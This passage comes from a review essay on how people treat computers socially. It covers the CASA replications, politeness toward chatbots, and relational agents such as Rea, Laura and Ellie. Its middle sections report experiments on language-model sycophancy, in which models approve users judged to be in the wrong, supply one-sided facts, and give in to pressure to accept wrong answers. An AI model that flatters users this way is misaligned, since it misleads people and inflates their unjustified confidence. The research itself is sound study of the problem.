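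I think the small sample is the most likely reason such a large effect disappeared. The novelty explanation is possible but largely untested. Either one contradicts Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way regardless of experience, and only the explanation about connected computers is compatible with that claim. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) still call the core assumption of CASA valid and treat Heyselaar's result as a possible limit that applies to desktop computers, although the original thesis made no exception for machines that people had got used to.

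### A robot and a chatbot

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1999 paper and records it as failed. In that attempt, a conceptual replication by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), 107 students in Munich talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and announced a plan to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper aloud, either to Pepper itself, to a different robot or to a tablet computer.

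If people were sparing the robot's feelings, Pepper should have got its highest ratings when it asked for them itself. On a five-point scale of likeability, it scored 3.05 when it asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither these scores nor the ratings of the conversation's quality differed significantly. Only five of the students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so Pepper was new to most of them, and Heyselaar's explanation predicts a social response under that condition.

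The experiment was still too small to settle the question. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The students also rated the conversation above 4 out of 5, so perhaps few of them had any criticism to soften.

A more recent study, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), from Tilburg University, closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbot messages written in a "conversational human voice", a personal and informal style. Messages in this style gave users a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, which in turn improved their attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Humanlike wording thus still influenced users after chatbots became common. The smaller effects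 fit the idea that familiarity weakens social responses, but replications often find smaller effects than the originals for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

### Responses to agents and to people

The Stanford experiment compared one computer with another, so it could not have shown that people are as polite to computers as they are to each other, even if its result had held up. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used an experiment on text conversations to challenge the idea that people interact with computers as they do with each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they took for human than they did with a computer interviewer.

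*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that made this kind of comparison and pooled results from 146 of them. It included only studies in which the artificial agent performed as well as the human partner. The agents ranged from robots to virtual characters and chatbots, and some had a hidden human operator. The table gives differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means a weaker response to the agent than to the human partner.

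| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting the partner with intentional action | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
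| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Adapting to the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

People were less considerate towards agents than towards other people, but depended on both about equally. The analysis did not treat politeness as a separate category, but sparing a computer's feelings seems closest to moral engagement and helping, both of which were clearly weaker towards agents. The CASA thesis therefore seems to describe how people work with machines better than how much they care about them.

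People rated agents as less competent than humans who performed equally well, yet relied on both to the same degree. Some of the difference in ratings may have come from appearance. Where the agent and the human looked alike, the gaps in likeability and competence shrank to −0.06 and −0.17 and were no longer significant. The trust results varied considerably between studies, and the evidence for equal trust is weaker for what people said than for how they behaved.

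It is reasonable for people to rely equally on partners that perform equally well. Zhou and colleagues excluded comparisons with an agent that performed worse, so their results don't show that people would rely less on such an agent. The pooled studies date from 2003 to 2024, so the results are not mainly about language models.

### Politeness towards language models

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early CASA experiments typically involved a single session, whereas current chatbots can adapt to a user over time. A failure to find politeness towards older computers therefore does not show that people are indifferent to an assistant that answers them fluently, and developers can no longer cite the Stanford result as proof that users will be polite to one.

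Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, counted the polite expressions that 1,684 people used while completing a series of written tasks with a conversational AI. The system appeared with no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Politeness declined as the session went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of the second task, and it declined faster than in an existing set of conversations between humans. The human face, a minimal humanlike cue, slowed the decline.

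The decline could be a small-scale version of the fading that Heyselaar proposed, or people may simply write more tersely once they settle into a task. If her explanation is right, people who use AI every day should also be less polite. Frequent users did seem less polite in the raw figures, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. According to *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), the experiment ran from May to July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so people may behave differently with current assistants.

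In the records of ordinary use that *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) analysed, people said "please" less in their first message than shortly afterwards, the reverse of what usually happens between humans. The paper suggests that users begin as if typing into a search engine and then become more conversational. They generally said thanks in their last message. Speaking may also make people more polite. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 25 students used more polite expressions when they spoke to ChatGPT than when they typed, and also rated it as more conscious. That result needs repeating, since the sample was small and came from one university.

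Most people are not especially courteous to language-model assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening or acknowledgement. Only 5.6% were polite, and 0.9% were rude. These figures describe how people phrase requests, not whether they would soften a bad review when the assistant itself asks for one. A Stanford-style test of that would have to compare ratings given in the chat with ratings the user believes the assistant cannot see. Bluntness is also a poor sign of caution, since a blunt user may still accept every answer.

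## Flattery by computers

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had a computer praise its users and told some of them beforehand that the praise would be random. The praise still improved these users' mood and their opinion of the computer. The subject has become more pressing because language models are prone to sycophancy, meaning that they agree with users or approve of them excessively. In recent experiments, people trusted sycophantic models more than critical ones and became more convinced that they were in the right, even when other people had judged them to be in the wrong.

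### The animal-guessing game

The 41 participants were undergraduates who knew how to use computers. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) describes the procedure. In each of twelve rounds, the participant secretly thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes/no questions and then made a guess, which was usually wrong. The participant typed in a question that would help it to recognise the animal next time. The computer then praised participants in two of the groups, but only asked those in a third to begin the next round. The researchers told one of the praised groups several times that the feedback was based on a comparison with hundreds of other players. They told the other that it was random and had nothing to do with what they typed.

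People who received the random praise reported a better mood than those who received none. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Those who thought the praise was sincere responded similarly.

The random praise carried no information about the user's questions or the computer's abilities, so the higher opinion of the computer had no basis in its performance. But the experiment could not show whether flattery makes people rely on a computer too much, because the computer gave no advice and the researchers measured only questionnaire answers. With only about 14 people in each group, the similar ratings for sincere and random praise do not prove that the two work equally well. Some participants may also have forgotten or disbelieved the warning by the time the compliments arrived.

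Chiasson compared praise with neutral feedback in a similar game, played by 33 university students and 39 children aged 10 to 12. On a five-point scale, students who received praise rated the computer at 3.71, against 3.31 for those who received neutral feedback. Praise made little difference to how well the students thought they had played (3.19 against 3.01). Chiasson concluded that praise affected adults but not children. Her figures support a weaker conclusion. She had decided to count a result only if two kinds of statistical test both gave p ≤ .01, and among the adults only the ratings of the computer's feedback met that standard. The difference in opinion of the computer was nearly as large among children (0.32 points) as among adults (0.40), and the two age groups' responses to praise did not differ significantly.

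Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, summarise their earlier experiment on flattery by computers. People with a lot of computer experience felt better after being flattered, tended to believe the flattery and judged the computer's performance more favourably. People with little experience did not respond in this way. This fits poorly with Heyselaar's idea that social responses to computers fade with familiarity, although people who had used computers for years by 2004 would not have been used to receiving compliments from them.

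### How often language models approve

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models, among them GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of their users' actions. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. A language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated how many of the replies that took a clear position approved of the user's action.

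On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points. In the advice cases, humans approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful actions and 51% of the Reddit posters. The human baseline for the Reddit posters was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts where the forum's vote went against the poster. The figures of 48%, 47% and 51% average about 49%, and a relative increase over a baseline of zero can't be calculated.

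The 47% is the rate of approval among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of a harmful plan. The median model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so explicit approval amounted to roughly a tenth of the total. The Reddit result is more worrying, because the models excused about half of the people whom others had blamed.

A model's approval is weaker evidence that a user is in the right if the model also approves of users in the wrong. Suppose a model approved of every user in the right and 51% of those in the wrong. Its approval would be 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as likely for a user in the right as for one in the wrong. Someone who began with a 50% chance of being in the right should then raise that estimate to about 66%. If the model approved of fewer users in the right, the estimate should rise less.

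Newer models still have the problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of texts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. Without special instructions, it cleared both sides of blame in 24.6% of the pairs.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of sycophancy in three preregistered experiments, whose plans they had recorded before collecting the data. The 2,405 participants lived in the United States. In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had approved. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that the researchers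 had modified to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version approved about as often as leading commercial systems.

The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, "AI" or "human" label varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
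|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Stated likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25%, and their willingness to repair the relationship through actions such as apologising or changing their own behaviour fell by about 10%. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The analysis of the letters was exploratory, but it came closer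 to measuring behaviour than the ratings did.

For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a reason to call the users' extra confidence misplaced. The live chats have no such standard, since the model and the researchers heard only one side. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which opinions might change. Some participants may therefore have been right, and a critical model would have misled them. A sycophantic model is dangerous because it gives users much the same approval whether or not they deserve it.

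### Warm wording and the label "AI"

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment also varied how humanlike the replies sounded. Some were neutral and machine-like, while others were warm and informal, with wording such as "Hey there." The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Sycophancy seemed to increase trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. This was the only significant effect of style on how people saw the adviser, and its confidence interval almost reached zero.

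A machine-like reply that took the user's side was about as persuasive as a friendly one, so making an assistant sound colder would probably not prevent misplaced trust. The researchers fixed the verdict and changed only its wording, so they did not test whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. They also tested only a single written reply. A character with a face and a voice, or one that a person talks to for months, could have a larger effect.

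In the second experiment, everyone read neutrally worded replies, but the researchers told some people that an AI had written them and others that a person had. People who thought the adviser was human rated it about 1.1 points higher for integrity and 0.6 points higher for capability, and were more willing to return. But the label did not significantly change people's sense of being right, their willingness to make amends, or the effect of sycophancy on either. Someone who measured only trust could therefore have wrongly concluded that the AI label protected people from sycophancy.

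Participants who saw the adviser as more objective responded more strongly to its approval. This correlation does not prove that seeming objective caused the stronger response. But participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest", and a user who mistakes agreement for an impartial opinion has little reason to discount it.

### One-sided facts and validation

The same mistake appeared in discussions of politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) outlines the experiments' designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version instructed to affirm their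 views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

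Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They had some reason to call the disagreeable chatbots biased, because these had instructions to challenge whatever the user believed. But the sycophantic chatbots were biased too, because they had instructions to support whatever the user believed.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which sycophantic chatbots usually combine. Some versions gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the user or disagreed without giving any. One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme and certain, and validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the conversation. If this holds generally, removing the compliments but keeping the selective facts would make a chatbot less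 pleasant but not much less misleading. Personal advice may work similarly, since sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues mathematically that selective facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule about numbers. The true rule is "even numbers", but the person suspects "multiples of four". A sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that fit the suspicion, such as 8, 12 and 20. These also fit the true rule, so none of the examples is false. But there are half as many multiples of four as even numbers, so any particular multiple of four is twice as likely to appear if the narrower rule is true. A person who assumes that the examples are a fair sample should therefore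 double the odds on "multiples of four" each time. After three examples the odds are eight times what they were, and the person has not seen a number such as 6 or 10 that would have exposed the mistake.

In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a rule with the help of a chatbot. Of those who used a default GPT model, 5.9% found the true rule, "even numbers", compared with 29.5% of those who instead saw random sequences that fitted the rule. The default model's effect was indistinguishable from that of a model explicitly instructed to confirm the user's guess. Because this task had a right answer, it gives clearer evidence than the political discussions do that sycophancy can leave people with unjustified confidence.

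### Is it approval that people trust, or criticism that they distrust?

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval without a neutral condition, so their experiments cannot show how much of the gap came from people liking approval rather than resenting criticism. They explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and checked that participants perceived it as intended.

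Naveed and Fain instead used a model's ordinary behaviour as the baseline. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. A fourth version, the default, had no such instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the default on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

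This suggests that the trust gap between Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic and critical models arose partly because the critical models lowered trust. The default model was already quite sycophantic, so approval may still have an effect. In one benchmark, the default model agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model.

The ratings were also a poor guide to reliability. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. Participants did not knowingly prefer a less reliable assistant, because they never saw these tests and had rated the assistant on policy questions without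 agreed answers, where they had little chance of discovering how easily it would give in. The instructions may have changed the assistant's tact as well as its willingness to disagree, and the study could not separate the two.

The effects on people's opinions were weaker than in the larger experiments by Rathje and colleagues. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 26% to 28% of discussions with the others. This fits Rathje and colleagues' findings, but only about 50 people used each version. In a second study, 198 people wrote e-mails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final e-mails were about equally good across versions. Sycophancy may do less damage when a task is easy and the user can judge the result.

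Developers can make models less sycophantic. According to Stanford (2026), even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies have much reason to reduce sycophancy, since people prefer sycophantic models and say they would use them again. Developers also train models to satisfy users in the short term, so favourable ratings can reinforce sycophancy.

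### From random praise to tailored approval

The computer in the animal game could have paid the same compliments to anybody, but a language model can use the details of a person's own story to explain why that person behaved well. It can also be sycophantic while contradicting the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". Praise for a question about an animal concerned something the player had already done, whereas approval after a quarrel can affect whether somebody apologises.

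The recent experiments are a partial conceptual replication of Fogg and Nass. They used far larger samples and support the general claim that approval from a computer improves people's opinion of it and of themselves. The size of the original effect remains uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism, while Fogg and Nass compared praise with a plain request to continue. The effects on moral judgement and political certainty are new findings, since the animal game did not measure anything similar.

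These experiments also do not repeat the most surprising part of the 1997 study, in which people knew that the praise was random. Telling people that a reply comes from an AI is a much weaker warning, because an AI's approval could still be a considered judgement. In an equivalent test, researchers would tell users that the model had instructions to take their side whatever they said.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed that it would validate any position and no longer knew which of its replies to believe. Some lost confidence in work it had praised, while others found the validation therapeutic. These accounts can't show how common either response is, but they suggest that recognising flattery sometimes stops it from working, contrary to what Fogg and Nass found with their 41 students.

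## Laura and Ellie: agents that build relationships and invite confidences

Praise can improve a person's opinion of a computer within minutes, but some designers wanted people to form a longer relationship with a character and tell it about their finances, habits or health. Rea made small talk before asking clients about money, an exercise adviser called Laura chatted with people every day for a month, and a virtual interviewer called Ellie asked about mental health. People who used a friendlier Laura liked it more than those who used a businesslike version, but they exercised no more. People confided more in Ellie when they believed a computer controlled it than when they believed a human did.

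### Small talk from Rea

As a virtual estate agent, Rea had to ask what users could afford, an intrusive question from a stranger. Bickmore and Cassell (2001), in *Relational Agents*, therefore gave Rea a program that kept a running estimate of Rea's closeness to the user. Each topic required a minimum level of closeness. If the estimate was too low for a question about money, Rea first talked about the weather, the laboratory or the cost of living in Boston. The small talk itself raised the estimate. After many of these remarks, the program registered only that the user had replied, not what they had said.

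Eighteen people, mostly students, then played someone looking for an apartment. A hidden experimenter operated Rea, following scripts that matched the program's output. In one version Rea discussed only business, and the other added small talk to the same script. Rea asked how much each person could pay and offered an apartment that was too large and cost twice that amount. It then offered one of the right size for 50% more than the person could afford and said the price was negotiable. Afterwards participants filled in a trust questionnaire and stated what they would pay for the second apartment. For example, someone who could afford $1,000 a month would have been quoted $1,500, and an offer of $1,200 would have closed 40% of the gap between the two.

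Small talk made almost no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted Rea less than introverts did when it talked only about business, and about as much when it made small talk. Small talk had no significant effect on what people would pay. *Negotiated Collusion*, Cassell and Bickmore's longer account of this work, reports that it did affect how knowledgeable Rea seemed to users with certain personality traits. That is a small example of misplaced trust, because chatting about the weather did not improve Rea's knowledge of property.

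A larger experiment made the researchers doubt their own explanation. In *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell had 58 people talk to Rea, either as a life-sized figure on a screen or over a telephone, while looking at the same apartments. People who used the telephone liked Rea more, felt closer to it, and thought it warmer and better informed, although the researchers had expected the body to make small talk more effective. The visible Rea often looked away before speaking and smiled only at fixed points in the conversation, so it may have seemed cold.

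The link between small talk and extroverts' trust appeared again, but only with the visible Rea, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of it came from the embodied version without small talk, which introverts trusted unusually highly and extroverts unusually little. Bickmore and Cassell concluded that small talk might not have built trust at all. People may instead have preferred a character whose manner resembled their own. The data cannot settle this, because the analysis divided 58 people among 16 combinations of small talk, medium, personality and how often they took the initiative, with an average of fewer than four people in each.

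### A month with Laura

A conversation about an apartment is too short for much of a relationship to develop, so Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard tested Laura, an animated exercise adviser, in people's homes for 30 days. They published the results in 2005. An adviser that people wanted to return to could keep them using online health programmes, which lose most of their users. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (Scholten, Kelders and Van Gemert-Pijnen, 2017) cites open-access mental health programmes that only 0.5% or 1% of users completed.

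Each conversation lasted about ten minutes. Laura spoke with a synthetic voice, gestured and changed expression, and the user replied by choosing a phrase from a menu. Bickmore and Picard chose menus because of their experience with Rea. Even with a human operator interpreting what people said, Rea's fixed stock of replies had made people feel it wasn't listening. With a menu, the designers could write a suitable reply to everything the user could say.

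The researchers randomly assigned 101 adults to three groups, and 89 completed the month. Everyone recorded their exercise, wore a pedometer, and received progress charts and information about walking. The first group had no character. The second discussed progress and obstacles each day with a businesslike Laura. The third had a friendly Laura that covered the same matters but also made small talk, joked, sympathised, referred to earlier conversations and appeared closer on the screen.

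Bickmore and Picard measured the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from psychotherapy research. Its 36 items cover the bond between helper and client (how much they like and trust each other) and their agreement on tasks and on goals. The researchers reworded some items to suit a machine. For example, participants rated whether Laura understood them "at least in the best way she can".

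| Outcome | No character | Businesslike Laura | Friendly Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 27 (1–7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 (1–7) | – | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 (1–7) | – | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1–7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose an affectionate farewell | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days per week with over 30 minutes' activity, days 22–30 | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
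| Steps per day, days 22–30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
| Days per week with over 30 minutes' activity, two weeks after the trial | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 |

People liked the friendly Laura more and were more eager to keep working with it. At the end of the last session, the menu offered a choice between "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", and about twice as many users of the friendly version as of the other version chose the affectionate farewell. Three of them pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

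The evidence for a stronger bond is weaker. Bickmore and Picard reported significant differences on day 7 (t = 1.75) and day 27 (t = 2.26), using one-sided tests. But with about 30 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations give t values of only about 0.9 and 1.2, which are not significant. The researchers may have adjusted for another variable, such as gender, which they had balanced across the groups. The results for liking and farewells remain significant without adjustment.

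All three groups became more active during the month, but the differences between them were not significant, so friendliness did not lead to more exercise. Yet when Bickmore and Picard asked participants who had been most helpful in getting them to exercise, more named Laura than friends, family or a workout partner, leaving aside those who answered "none of the above". Users' reports that an agent helped them are therefore poor evidence that the help worked.

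Many participants were already exercising for 30 minutes a day before the trial, so they had little room to improve. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura exercised enough on an average of 5.66 days in the final week, compared with 3.36 days for those without a character. This suggests that a daily conversation with an adviser can help inactive people, but the evidence is weak because the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial had begun and it contained fewer than 50 people. The comparison also gives no evidence that Laura's friendliness mattered, because it combined the two versions.

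Friendliness may still have had a modest benefit, because with 30 people per group the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more. Bickmore and Picard also suggested that a bond might not be enough without closer agreement on tasks and goals, which the friendly version did not improve. In the two weeks after Laura disappeared, activity fell in every group. The fall was largest among people who had used the friendly version, which resembles learners' dependence on the coach in Tactical Iraqi, but it was almost as large in the other groups.

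The trial shows that people can become fonder of an adviser without following more of its advice. It does not show that they trusted Laura too much. Laura's advice was standard and sound, so following more of it would have done most of them good.

Most of the people Laura's designers interviewed found her conversations repetitive at some point, even though the scripts were varied. One had been eager at first to do whatever Laura asked, but "towards the end I could tell what she was going to say". A language model would largely remove this weakness, so a character built on one might hold people's interest for longer than a month. Twelve years after the trial, Scholten and colleagues still called for long-term studies of when characters like Laura can maintain a productive relationship.

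### Ellie and the absent human

Ellie was a virtual woman who interviewed people about their health and mood. Researchers at the University of Southern California built Ellie partly because patients hide embarrassing facts from doctors. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues suggested that patients might disclose more to a virtual interviewer that seemed supportive and "safe". People may have talked to Ellie either because it seemed like a sympathetic person or because they knew it wasn't one.

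Gale Lucas and her colleagues separated these possibilities in 2014. They recruited 239 adults for an interview that imitated a clinic's intake appointment, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the virtual interviewer and told others that a human did. Both groups saw the same character, so the comparison concerned their beliefs about who or what controlled it.

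People who thought they were dealing only with a computer said they were less afraid to disclose and spoke more openly, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers judged them more willing to disclose, so the effect went beyond self-reports. Lucas and her colleagues attributed it to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

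The experiment supports the claim that these participants were more open, but not the stronger claim in USC Today, the university's news service, that they were more honest. A patient who reports more symptoms may be hiding less or exaggerating more, and only an independent source such as medical records could show which. The effect also may not apply to every kind of conversation. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, people disclosed about as much to artificial agents as to humans. Fear of judgement probably matters more in an interview about mental health than in a chat about hobbies.

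Lucas said in an interview that participants felt their responses were "not currently being observed", according to *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014), a notice from her institute. But an automated interview can still produce a recording that a clinician, an employer or a company reviews later. Someone who confides in a machine because they assume nobody will see the answers may be trusting it too much, even if it responds perfectly. This is a practical concern for soldiers, since the US Army helped fund the research and symptoms in an official record can affect a military career.

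### When a face makes people guarded

An earlier experiment suggested that a face could discourage disclosure. In 1996 Lee Sproull and colleagues compared a computer that asked questions as text with one that asked them through a talking female face. People who answered the face felt less relaxed and presented themselves more positively, scoring higher on questionnaires that detect answers meant to look good. According to Bickmore and Cassell's summary, they also wrote significantly less about themselves and skipped more questions. The results differed by sex, with men disclosing more to the face and women disclosing more to the text display.

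The results for Ellie and the talking face are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Sproull and colleagues added a face while everyone knew the questions came from a computer, whereas Lucas and colleagues kept the face and changed what people believed about who was behind it. The table lists these experiments with two others that, like Lucas's, changed only the belief.

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
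|---|---|---|---|
| Sproull and colleagues | Text or a talking face | The questions came from a computer | People presented themselves more favourably to the face and wrote less |
| Lucas and colleagues, 2014 | "A computer controls it" or "a human controls it" | Virtual interviewer | People feared disclosure less and were more open with the "computer" |
| Shechtman and Horowitz | "A computer program" or "a person next door" | Scripted text, with no face | People made more effort to relate to the "person" |
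| Szczuka and colleagues | A human or AI label | Dating profiles written by a language model | The label made no significant difference to closeness |

In Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment, participants discussed the desert survival problem with a program that gave scripted replies. Those who thought they were talking to a person spent longer on the discussion and used over four times as much language concerned with the relationship. In the Ellie study, however, people were less willing to reveal things about themselves when they thought they were talking to a human. People may hide an embarrassing fact because they want to get on with somebody. Bickmore and Picard objected that Shechtman and Horowitz's program made hardly any friendly conversation, so the experiment could not show how people would treat a character such as Laura.

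In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) asked 307 people to rate ten written answers from a potential partner, all written by a language model. Participants felt as close to the supposed AI as to the supposed human, and their reactions depended on how good and how humanlike the answers seemed. However, they only read the partner's answers and did not have to confess anything themselves, so the fear that Lucas and her colleagues studied hardly arose.

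Together, these experiments suggest that a face and a human audience can each make people more guarded. To compare the two effects directly, a researcher would need four groups, one for each combination of face or no face and supposed human listener or none. People might disclose the most to a plain text box they believe is automated, which would be evidence against the idea that an interviewer needs a body to win confidences.

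A later study by Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), points the other way. It found that soldiers returning from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous version of the military's standard form. In a second, larger sample, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Anonymity cannot explain the result, because both methods were anonymous. But besides having a face, the interviewer spoke, listened and tried to build rapport, and a faceless chatbot can do much of that.

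### Warmth, competence and trust in chatbots

With language models, researchers can vary a conversational partner's manner in free conversation, which the designers of Rea and Laura could not do. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. They used instructions to the model to vary its warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) for 58 participants, and its cognitive empathy (inferring what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57. Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and every participant talked with the chatbot under all nine combinations of their group's two qualities.

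Participants discussed biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated each version of the chatbot after two interactions with it. The table shows how much the average ratings, on a seven-point scale, changed when a quality went from its lowest to its highest level.

| Quality increased | Trust | Humanlikeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | Not significant | +3.02 |
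| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 | +0.53 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | +0.49 | Not significant |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, while warmth did more to make the chatbot seem human. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people do not confuse a kind chatbot with a capable one. Warmth still raised trust, but mostly between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly assistant friendlier may add little. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but did not make people trust it more.

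Kadambi and colleagues also write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and increased frustration. Their statistics do not support this as a general pattern. Warmth reduced frustration on average, and they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence for either outcome.

A more important limitation for the question of misplaced trust is that the experiment recorded only ratings, so it cannot show whether people accepted wrong answers. A chatbot that gives a false answer fluently could also have seemed competent. People also rated the more competent versions as warmer, and they rated the warmer versions as slightly more competent, much as Rea's small talk made the system seem more capable.

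### Longer use and humanlike voices

Two interactions are too few to build much of a relationship. The closest modern counterpart to Laura's trial is a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. They assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

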